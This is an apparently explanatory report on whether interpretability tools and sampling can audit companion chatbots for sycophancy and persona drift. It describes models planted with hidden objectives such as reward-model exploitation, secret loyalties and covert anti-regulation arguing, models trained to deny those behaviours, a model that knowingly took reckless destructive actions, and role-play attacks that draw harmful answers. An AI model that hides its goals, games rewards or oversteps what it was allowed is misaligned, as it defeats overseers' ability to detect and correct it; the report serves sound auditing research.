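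As with transcripts, one clear case can show that something is present in a model, though ideally the tester would also use steering to confirm that it affects behaviour. To show that a fault is absent, the tester has to know that the tests covered the inputs that matter and that the tool would have detected the fault. The second is hard to check because each tool can miss faults in its own ways.

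### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe usually calculates the probability that a trait is present as

probability = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the activation, w is a learned direction, b is a learned constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This takes so little computation that a company could run a probe on every reply. But a probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already have thought of the fault. It then learns whatever separates the two groups of examples. If all the emotionally dependent users in Parlour's examples were writing about a break-up, the probe might simply detect break-ups.

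A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. Researchers train it on a very large number of activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few parts from a long list:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training penalises errors in the sum and using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers then label the features, often by having another model read the texts in which each one is strongest. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

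The sum is only approximate, and an auditor who reads the features can't see what it leaves out. A label can also be wrong. For example, a feature called "guilt" might respond to any apology. The features also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. If few of those texts showed someone gradually stop mentioning their friends, the autoencoder may have no feature for it, and the auditor would have no reason to notice the gap.

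### Circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens

Features show what is active in a network, but not how one feature affects another. Circuit tracing tries to show this for a single prompt. In the version Anthropic published in 2025, researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from features, then graph how those features influence one another and the model's next word. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

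The graph applies only to that one prompt, and the substitute may work differently from the real network, so the researchers check the graph by steering. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. Circuit tracing is therefore better suited to explaining a known fault than to searching for new ones. If Parlour's model told a user to stop taking medicine, the developer could try to trace why, but a conversation with months of stored memories would be far longer than the prompts in those studies.

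A newer tool gives its results as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It starts from an activation h in the middle of the network and estimates how a small change in h would affect the final layer, from which the network produces its next word. For one text, the answer is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, including the effects on later words:

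J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The function norm rescales the activation, W (the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores) gives each word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate concepts the model could generally put into words from those that matter only in one context.

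When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They also tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit the biases of the models that scored it in training, and its list included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its list included "secretly" and "trick". The results are encouraging, although the researchers already knew what was wrong with both models.

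The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, a unit of text that is often a short word. "Jealous" might therefore appear, but "emotional dependence" would not. Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. More importantly, most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens can read. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the readable part, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, though it struggled with complex reasoning. If a companion's flattery is more automatic than planned, it may never appear on the list.

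Role-play makes the list harder to interpret. The lens sometimes shows "fake" or "fictional" when a model recognises a test, but "fictional" also appears when Claude plays another character. On Parlour, where every conversation involves a character, that word alone would be weak evidence that the model had recognised a test.

Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its activations even without an interruption, and its behaviour improved. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement, so they were responsible for much of it. But another kind of training might produce the words without the behaviour, and a tester would need a similar removal experiment to tell the difference.

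Outsiders can use the lens if they have a model's weights. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Parlour rents its model and receives only text, so it would need the developer to run this or any other tool that looks inside the model.

### Searching for a planted fault

To find out how well these tools work, researchers need a model with a known fault. In 2025, Anthropic deliberately trained one and gave it to four teams who didn't know what the fault was. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes the result.

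The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models (the networks that score answers during training) rate highly, even when the ratings are flawed. The model had learned about such flaws from invented documents. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws that it had read about in training but had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned the general objective rather than a set of specific behaviors.

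Three of the four teams found the model's objective. These three had its weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. The exercise can't show how much the activations contributed, because there were only four teams and the three that succeeded also had the training data, which contained the documents that had taught the model its objective.

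In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, emotional bonding and secret loyalties, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They made four copies for each behaviour, each trained differently, for a total of 56 models. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Before this training, models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents admitted it about 51% of the time when asked directly, and those that had learned it from sample conversations did so about 9% of the time. The more effective of two methods for training models not to admit it reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

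An AI agent then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could make up to ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best two sets of tools raised this above 50% without looking inside the model. Both used a second model to generate many varied prompts, ran them all, and gave the agent the results.

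One of these tools has the audited model write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed a model that gave gushing feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. When the model wrote as the user, it introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher, a detail it had picked up from its training conversations. The model then gave gushing feedback when the agent sent such messages back to it. An auditor of Parlour's model could use the same method to look for kinds of user who trigger a fault, if the service lets the model write the user's messages.

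Internal tools gave mixed results. The best was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. In one group of 14 models, the agent did better with the oracle than with conversation alone on eight behaviours. The largest gain was on a model that subtly argued against AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 88% of audits with the oracle and in none without it. Sparse autoencoders helped less often, but they also exposed a version of this behaviour that the agent had always missed. The agent received a list of the features most active across 50 generic prompts, and several concerned AI governance and regulatory frameworks. It then asked the model about regulation and confirmed the behaviour.

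This is some of the best evidence that examining activations can partly overcome the coverage problem. The model's activations on fifty unremarkable prompts pointed to a subject that the auditor hadn't thought to raise. The method worked because the activations contained signs of the subject even when nobody mentioned it. A fault that only a particular kind of user triggers may not show up this way on ordinary prompts.

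Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could miss the right answer even when a tool produced the right evidence. The agent often used a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. It followed false leads, and it sometimes encountered the planted behaviour without identifying it as the fault. A human auditor might do better, but would still have to pick the few relevant features from a long list.

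The results are somewhat reassuring for companion makers, because flattery and emotional bonding were among the easiest faults to find. The models with these faults showed them in nearly every response. But a companion that fosters dependence only in users who are already isolated would be more like the model that changed its manner for one group of people.

Even a fairly good audit gives limited reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a hidden fault of this kind. If the audit would find the fault half the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 11%. Repeating the audit may not help much. Sixteen audits by conversation alone never found the anti-regulation behaviour in some of the models, because all the audits had the same blind spot.

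Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the behaviour changes from the additional training that plants them are concentrated in a few directions in the weights. It describes a method that subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change. Because the method works on the weights, the tester doesn't have to guess which inputs would reveal the change. But it requires both versions of the model, and a fault that developed gradually throughout training might not be concentrated in so few directions.

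### What developers have concluded from internal evidence

Anthropic includes evidence from inside its models in its assessments before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it tried activation oracles, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders as practical tools. Later system cards show what this evidence can add.

The clearest example is Mythos 5, which in tests sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them. That would make it less likely that the model simply didn't recognise the actions as wrong, so teaching it more rules might not be enough to fix the problem. A transcript alone might not have settled whether the model was aware. However, the finding explains a fault that behavioural tests had already exposed, and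 it doesn't predict how often customers will encounter it.

Overall judgements of a model's risk depend on many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, found no new concerning alignment properties compared with a model the company had rated as a very low alignment risk. In September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Its earlier assessments, including evidence from inside the models, had supported a lower estimate.

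An outside reader makes a related criticism in the post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*. The reader praises the card's thoroughness but objects that many of the evaluators belong to the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The reader argues that some conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The criticism could also apply to interpretability tools when a related model labels the features or answers questions about the activations.

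### Estimating a rare output from the inside

A more ambitious use of activations is to estimate how often a model will fail without seeing it fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, was an early attempt. The sampling methods of Angell and colleagues take one query and estimate how often the model's random answers to it are harmful. Wu and Hilton instead removed the randomness from the answers and estimated how often a random input would make the model choose one particular token next.

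The simplest internal method measures the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then fits a bell curve to the gaps. It was barely better than ordinary sampling. Another method splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that makes the target token more likely and one containing the rest, then recombines parts from different inputs.

Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in both parts of the activation, and each unusual value occurs in one input in 1,000. A test of 1,000 inputs will probably contain one unusual value for each part, but not in the same input, so the tester sees no failure. Pairing every first part with every second part gives a million artificial activations, one of which would produce the failure. This gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million from only 1,000 runs of the model.

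The calculation is right only if the two parts vary independently. If the unusual values tend to occur together, the true rate is higher, and if they never occur together, it is zero. At Parlour, users who ask about stopping medication may also have the most emotional conversations, and the method ignores this kind of connection.

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on very small models with one, two or four layers, using inputs such as random hexadecimal characters or random Spanish words. The target outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model, and used 4.3 billion runs to find the true probabilities. Importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that produce the target and then correcting for the search, did better than the recombination method, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

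However, importance sampling only works if the search succeeds. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input into a code with a standard cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A dangerous behaviour with a trigger that nobody can guess might present a similar problem, which is why the researchers remained interested in internal methods even though they performed worse in the comparison.

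Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models. They point out that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule can't handle a zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know in practice.

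Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare output in stages. It first fits a smooth distribution to ordinary activations. It then draws artificial activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. The final estimate is the product of the shares that passed each stage:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage)

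If one activation in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. A new scoring rule accepts zeros and penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally. Under it, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the rule penalized underestimates more heavily, recombination scored best because its estimates are usually too high. Overestimates are often preferable to underestimates in a safety test, though a company that acted on every one would cancel some harmless releases.

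The errors were still large. The typical spread from one target token to the next ranged from a factor of about four to more than 1,000, depending on the setting. Some of the artificial activations may also not correspond to any text that a user could type. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

They also describe a 2026 study by Wilson Wu and colleagues, which calculates how a known distribution of inputs spreads through a network's layers without running the network on samples. This method can be more accurate than sampling, even for rare events. It comes closest to avoiding the coverage problem because it accounts for the whole distribution at once. But the study used wide, simple networks with random weights, and inputs that followed a bell curve. A trained language model has far more structure, and nobody can write a formula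 for what Parlour's users will type.

### The dispute over assurance

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic case in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped that developers would eventually give each new model something like a brain scan, with a high chance of detecting tendencies such as deception or a desire for power. He wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. His main argument was that behaviour alone can't show whether a model is deceptive, since a deceptive model would behave well in tests. He cited the 2025 auditing exercise as early evidence that the tools could help.

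A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training examples. Simple probes on the raw activations did very well. Probes that used the autoencoder's features did worse on the new kinds of message, which are the ones that matter most after release. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

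Neel Nanda, who leads that team, drew a broader conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that the tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and that researchers who find no sign of deception can't tell whether they have missed it. He didn't think behavioural tests were reliable enough either. He advised treating interpretability as one layer of protection among several. This is a more modest aim than Amodei's scan, but it still gives developers a reason to invest in interpretability.

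Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are good tools for discovering unknown concepts but poor ones for acting on known concepts. The evidence fits this distinction well. DeepMind tested for a fault that the researchers could define and label, a task that suits a probe. In *AuditBench*, the autoencoder helped when the agent had no specific fault to look for. Occasional help in finding an unsuspected fault may be more useful to a developer than a slightly better detector for a familiar one.

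In December 2025, Nanda's team proposed that researchers stop trying to understand networks completely and work on practical problems where they can measure success. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of complete understanding, partly because a real understanding of how a model works is more likely to hold in new situations than a tool that has only passed a benchmark. He is probably right that full assurance would require such understanding, because predicting behaviour on inputs nobody has run takes an account of the mechanism, which a detector that worked on past inputs doesn't provide. But the 2026 results favour Nanda's view of what developers can achieve now. The best audits didn't use internal tools and succeeded only a little more than half the time, and researchers have used a model's internals to estimate rare outputs only in tiny models.

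## Can a persona's behaviour be read from its prompt?

When a Parlour user writes a new character, whoever runs the network can process the description and look at the activations before anyone has talked to the character. Karny and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab built a tool that does this. Before the first message, it scores a chatbot's personality from its system prompt alone and shows the scores to the person who wrote the prompt.

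### From description to score

The tool covers eight traits: empathy, sociality, encouragement, humour, formality, toxicity, sycophancy and hallucination. Each has its own persona vector, built as described earlier for empathy, by taking the average activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over responses that show the trait and subtracting the average over responses that show its opposite. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the prompts that produced these responses.

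To score a new system prompt, they take the activations at its last token, a, and measure how far these extend along the persona vector, b:

s = a · b / ‖b‖

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, and ‖b‖ is the length of b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has three numbers instead of thousands. Compassionate responses average (5, 3, 2) and detached ones average (2, −1, 2). The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4, 0), and its length is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. If a user's prompt ends with the activations (2, 1, 7), its empathy score is

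s = (2×3 + 1×4 + 7×0) / 5 = 2

The 7 has no effect, because compassionate and detached responses don't differ on that number.

The researchers then rescale the scores so that users can compare traits. They had Haiku write prompts that expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible. They divide the user's score by the most extreme score from those prompts. If the most empathetic prompt scored 4, the user in the example would see 0.5 for "empathetic". A negative score appears under the opposite label, "unempathetic".

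These labels can mislead. In the example, the average compassionate response would score 5.4 and the average detached one 0.4. A prompt that scores 2 is closer to the detached responses, yet the tool would label it empathetic. Zero is the midpoint between a trait and its opposite only if the activations are centred there, and the published method has no step to ensure that.

### How well the scores fit

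To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Haiku write 25 more prompts per trait, five at each of five levels. For example, they asked for a prompt that would make an assistant express empathy at level 4 of 5. They then measured how closely the scores followed the requested levels using R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relationship with the levels accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no fit.

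| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, humour, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

The activations clearly reflect what these prompts ask for, but the comparison doesn't include any replies, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot with such a prompt would behave accordingly. The researchers recorded complete conversations in their later user study but didn't grade the replies and compare them with the scores.

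The traits were also unusually easy to identify from the test prompts. A model asked to write a prompt for level 4 sycophancy will probably describe flattery quite openly. *The Personality Trap* (2026) similarly found that when language models turned personality questionnaires into character descriptions, the descriptions closely mirrored some of the questionnaire items. A Parlour user is more likely to write, "She's always on my side, and she knows my ex was the problem," which invites a lot of flattery without mentioning it. A score that mainly detects words for the trait could do well on Haiku's prompts and miss this one.

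A comparison with simpler predictors would help to settle this. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses activations to predict whether a model will solve a problem, and compares the results with predictions from word frequencies alone and from prompt length alone. Karny and colleagues report no such comparison, although they found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same. They suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but their formula uses only the last token, so the cause remains unclear.

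Scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences, so participants in the user study had to write at least 100 characters with proper grammar. Parlour's users might write only a fragment, such as "goth gf, mean but secretly sweet", and its scores may be unreliable.

The researchers also used the 25 prompts per trait to choose which of the network's layers to read, then reported the fit on the same prompts. This makes the fit look better than it would on new prompts, but probably not by much, because they had to pick one layer for all eight traits.

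Of the three traits included for safety, toxicity fitted well, but sycophancy and hallucination were among the three worst. The researchers attribute the poor result for hallucination to its complexity, and suggest that refusals left them with fewer good examples of unsafe behaviour. Another likely reason is that toxicity and formality are largely matters of tone, which can appear in almost any reply, whereas sycophancy shows only when the user says something that deserves disagreement. The score is fixed before the user's first message, so it is the same for someone who wants a poem and someone who wants to stop taking medicine. Grok's instruction to reflect the tone of the user's post might have scored as friendly, even though the resulting tone would depend on the post.

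### Eighty people design a companion

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to each write a system prompt for a companion chatbot that would give emotional support. Participants guessed how strongly their chatbot would show each trait, then had ten minutes to chat with it and revise the prompt. Before chatting, 42 participants saw their chatbot's trait scores in a circular chart, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

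The eight traits and their opposites gave 16 labels, but no prompt scored as toxic, which left 15 to analyse. Participants' guesses differed significantly from the scores on 11 of these. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. The researchers call this an optimism bias.

However, the researchers compared the guesses with the tool's scores, not with the chatbots' behaviour, so the scores could be wrong instead of the guesses. The guesses rose and fell with the scores on all 15 labels (for empathy, the correlation was 0.68), so participants had a reasonable idea of which prompts would score higher and disagreed mainly about the level. The level depends on the scale, and a full score for empathy meant "as empathetic as Haiku's most extreme prompt", while a participant's 10 out of 10 meant whatever that person had in mind. The researchers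 acknowledge that converting the guesses to the tool's scale may have made them look more extreme. The largest gap was for "serious", which participants greatly underestimated. A badly placed zero on the tool's scale could produce such a gap by making ordinary prompts look serious.

Participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 on average, and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But it didn't lead them to revise more. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with the chart and 1.58 without it. The chart also didn't change how they altered their chatbots' personalities, or make them more confident about predicting unintended behaviour.

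Seeing the chart may have made participants trust the chatbot more. After the chat, average trust was 5.60 out of 7 with the chart and 5.13 without it (p = 0.042). This evidence is weak, because the chart group had reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart, and the change in trust over the session didn't differ significantly between the groups. Trust after the chat was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance.

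If the chart does raise trust without improving the design, it helps only users who trusted the chatbot too little. Extra trust makes a user whose companion flatters them more likely to act on bad advice.

Karny and colleagues suggest that transparency may be worth having anyway, because it supports autonomy and informed consent. That is a fair argument for an accurate chart, but someone who relies on an inaccurate one is worse informed than someone who knows they are guessing. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw in the chart that these weren't a priority, and then got false information from the chatbot. Such warnings could be very useful if they were usually right, but a single case can't show that they are.

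The lack of improvement isn't conclusive either. Ten minutes on a fairly easy task gave the chart little chance to help, and a study of 80 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

### Do activations predict the reply?

There is good reason to think a forecast from the prompt could work. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, found that a model's activations on a prompt already encode features of the whole response, such as its length and the model's confidence. *No Answer Needed* describes probes that read activations after a question and predict whether the coming answer will be correct. The probes worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as the model in the MIT study. They also beat methods that don't look inside the network, though correctness is much easier to check than flattery.

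The closest test of this idea on behaviour is He and Jiralerspong's *Context-Answer Metamodels* (2026). They had Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, write four answers to each of 500,000 prompts from a public collection of real chats. They then trained predictors to forecast the average activations of the answers from the activations of the prompt.

| Test prompts | R², linear predictor, last token only | R², neural network, whole prompt |
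|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same collection | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected behaviours | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The simple method, which is the more similar to a persona score, lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

Those figures only concern activations, so He and Jiralerspong also tested behaviour. They trained probes to recognise faults such as deception from the activations of real answers, then applied the probes to the forecast activations. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, labelled the actual answers. On 532 new WeirdChat prompts, the neural network's forecasts identified faulty answers better than predictors that inferred behaviour directly from the prompt's activations. This held for all four groups of behaviour, though some gains were small.

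So a prompt's activations contain information about the behaviour that follows. But these predictors learned from hundreds of thousands of prompts with their answers, while each persona vector came from at most 400 responses. The predictors also use the user's message, which a persona score never includes. And they predict a single reply, whereas a companion's conversation may run for hours. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that even the internal directions can change during a conversation.

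Another result suggests that much of the predictable part comes from the text itself. When He and Jiralerspong used activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, to forecast the activations of Qwen3.5's answers, the neural network's R² fell only from 0.86 to 0.81 in runs with 100,000 prompts. For Google's Gemma 4, it fell from 0.85 to 0.82. Parlour can't see inside its rented model, but it might be able to use an open one to read its characters' descriptions. However, if a persona score mostly reflects the text, Parlour can't use it to predict how a new model will play the same character differently.

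Models that reason before answering may be harder to read with persona scores, which are linear. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, when gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, reasoned at length, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a nonlinear one 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The gap between detecting a personality and predicting what it will do remains in larger models. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used 406 fictional characters to find directions for five broad personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. The directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with each trait from their opposites. Steering with them changed which statements about itself the model chose from a list, but had little effect on its open-ended replies. A direction can therefore identify a character's personality well but have little influence on what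 the character writes. It may still be useful for forecasting, because a direction can predict behaviour without causing it.

Measurements of a model may no longer apply after fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early in a model's training still steered the finished model. A developer might therefore be able to reuse a vector after an update, though a vector that steers the updated model well may not predict its behaviour well.

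*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) tested forecasts of behaviour after fine-tuning. The researchers trained models to show a persona on one kind of prompt, then had a grader measure how often it appeared there and on other kinds. When they converted both rates to positions on the normal curve, the relationship was often close to a straight line across models and training settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line is

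z(rate elsewhere) = z(rate on the trained kind) − 1

A persona that appears in 50% of replies to the kind of prompt used in training would then appear in 16% of replies to other prompts, and one that appears in 84% would appear in 50%. These forecasts are based on graded replies, not activations.

### Sampling replies instead

Parlour could also give the model a character's description, collect 300 replies to varied messages and have a grader count the sycophantic ones. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate will usually fall between about 7% and 13%. If none of the replies is sycophantic, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the true rate. This method works on a rented model and measures how often the model actually behaves sycophantically.

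Grading a model's ordinary replies is a good first step, even in research on persona vectors. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, sorted 53 traits in two open models into those the model already showed strongly, those that steering could bring out, and those that resisted steering. The full procedure took about 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor. A quick screen, which mainly graded ordinary replies to 20 to 40 prompts, put 92.5% of traits in the same category for one model and 88.5% for the other. Some of this agreement is built in, because the full procedure partly defines its categories by the same grades.

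Their results also suggest that Parlour should sample with each character's description. A psychologist marked ten of the traits as undesirable in a clinician, and neither model showed any of them strongly by default. But steering could greatly increase some, including enmeshment (an over-involvement that blurs personal boundaries) in one model and excessive validation in the other. A character's description might do the same, and a test of the model without that description would miss it. Traits can also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues steered one model towards two traits at once, and in 40 of 171 pairs both traits were much weaker than when steered separately. Separate scores for each trait may therefore be a poor guide to a character who combines several.

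Sampling can be no more accurate than the grader that labels the samples. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) calls graders' numerical scores unreliable at fine resolution, and uses a grader only to sort text into three coarse categories. Even then, people agreed with 79% of the grader's positive labels (a precision of 0.79), and the grader found 82% of the true cases (a recall of 0.82).

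Suppose a grader like this checks 300 replies, of which 60 are sycophantic. It finds 49 of them and wrongly flags 13 others, so its total of 62 is close to the true number. But if only three replies are sycophantic and it wrongly flags good replies at the same rate, it will report about 19, roughly six times the true number. Sampling is therefore better suited to traits that a character shows often than to rare faults. Persona scores don't avoid the problem, because Karny and colleagues used a grader to choose the responses used to build each vector.

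The main advantage of persona scores is that they take little compute. Sampling 300 replies from each of Character.AI's 18 million chatbots would mean generating 5.4 billion replies, while scoring the chatbots would take one pass over each description. A platform could score every character and sample replies only from those with the most suspicious scores.

Suppose Parlour has a million characters, of which 10,000 are strongly sycophantic. Suppose also that the 100,000 characters with the highest sycophancy scores include 6,000 of these, compared with about 1,000 if the scores were useless. Sampling only the high scorers would take 30 million replies instead of 300 million, but would miss the other 4,000 strongly sycophantic characters.

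Parlour could find out which is closer to the truth by scoring 300 real characters with an open model, sampling 300 replies from each on its own system (90,000 in total), grading the replies, and comparing the grades with the scores. It should also ask an ordinary chatbot to read each description and guess how sycophantic the character will be. If those guesses are as accurate as the scores, Parlour doesn't need to look at activations.

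## Can a persona's drift in long conversations be foreseen?

A score calculated from a character's description stays fixed, while the model playing the character can change over a long conversation. Bing's chatbot, for example, became Sydney mostly in long sessions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) during this kind of drift.

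### A map of 275 characters

The researchers started with 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester, ghost and hive. Another model wrote five system prompts for each role, and the model under study answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. Different characters would give different answers to these questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A grader checked how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the responses that qualified to get what they call a role vector.

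They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the role vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The first direction was very similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters towards the other. The default persona, which the model shows when it isn't asked to play a character, was almost at the same end as the consultants. On the other leading directions, it was closer to the middle.

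The first direction might mean something else in another model, so Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default persona − mean of the role vectors

The second mean includes only roles that the model played fully, without mentioning that it was an AI. The researchers calculate a reply's position on the axis in the same way as a persona score, but from the reply's average activations. A high position means the model is close to its default persona, and a low one means it is closer to the average character.

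Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. When the researchers pushed them away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be someone else, sometimes with an invented name and life story. Pushing them towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a villain.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, partly replicated this work but didn't repeat the drift experiment. Using 30 roles and 50 questions, they found almost the same English axis in Qwen, with a cosine similarity of 0.964 (1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated). Strong steering towards the assistant end also cut clearly harmful answers to a role-play attack from 51% to 23% across nine languages. However, the axis differed between languages, with its similarity to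 the English one ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

### Which conversations move the model

For that experiment, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The model under study had no system prompt, so it started as the default assistant.

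The persona generally drifted only slightly from its default position during coding and writing, but it moved well away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The details varied by model. Gemma also drifted somewhat when it helped with writing, and Llama moved more in philosophical conversations than in therapy-like ones. The messages that moved the persona farthest from the default included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. Technical questions and requests for checklists kept it close to the default.

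The simulated users are a weakness of this experiment. They were told the purpose of the role-play was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, so the conversations may have produced more drift than ordinary ones would. But simulated users in the coding conversations got the same instructions, so the instructions don't easily explain why therapy and philosophy were different. Simulated users can also drift. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tracked their activations in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages and found that they moved away from the user role as the conversations went on, with all four kinds of instructions tested. Lu and colleagues had people check their transcripts for naturalness, but they acknowledge that a study with human users is still needed.

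Fifteen turns is also short for a conversation with a companion. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), some participants had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over a few months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. A test that stops at 15 turns therefore leaves out much of the most intimate conversations.

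Drift doesn't necessarily grow with length. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real work sessions with AI agents, mostly coding, the longest of which had 2,484 user turns. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it preferred. A grader scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer matched the usual assistant style, and the researchers compared this with the score after meaningless text of the same length. On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the meaningless text. When the researchers tested one model on all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly after that.

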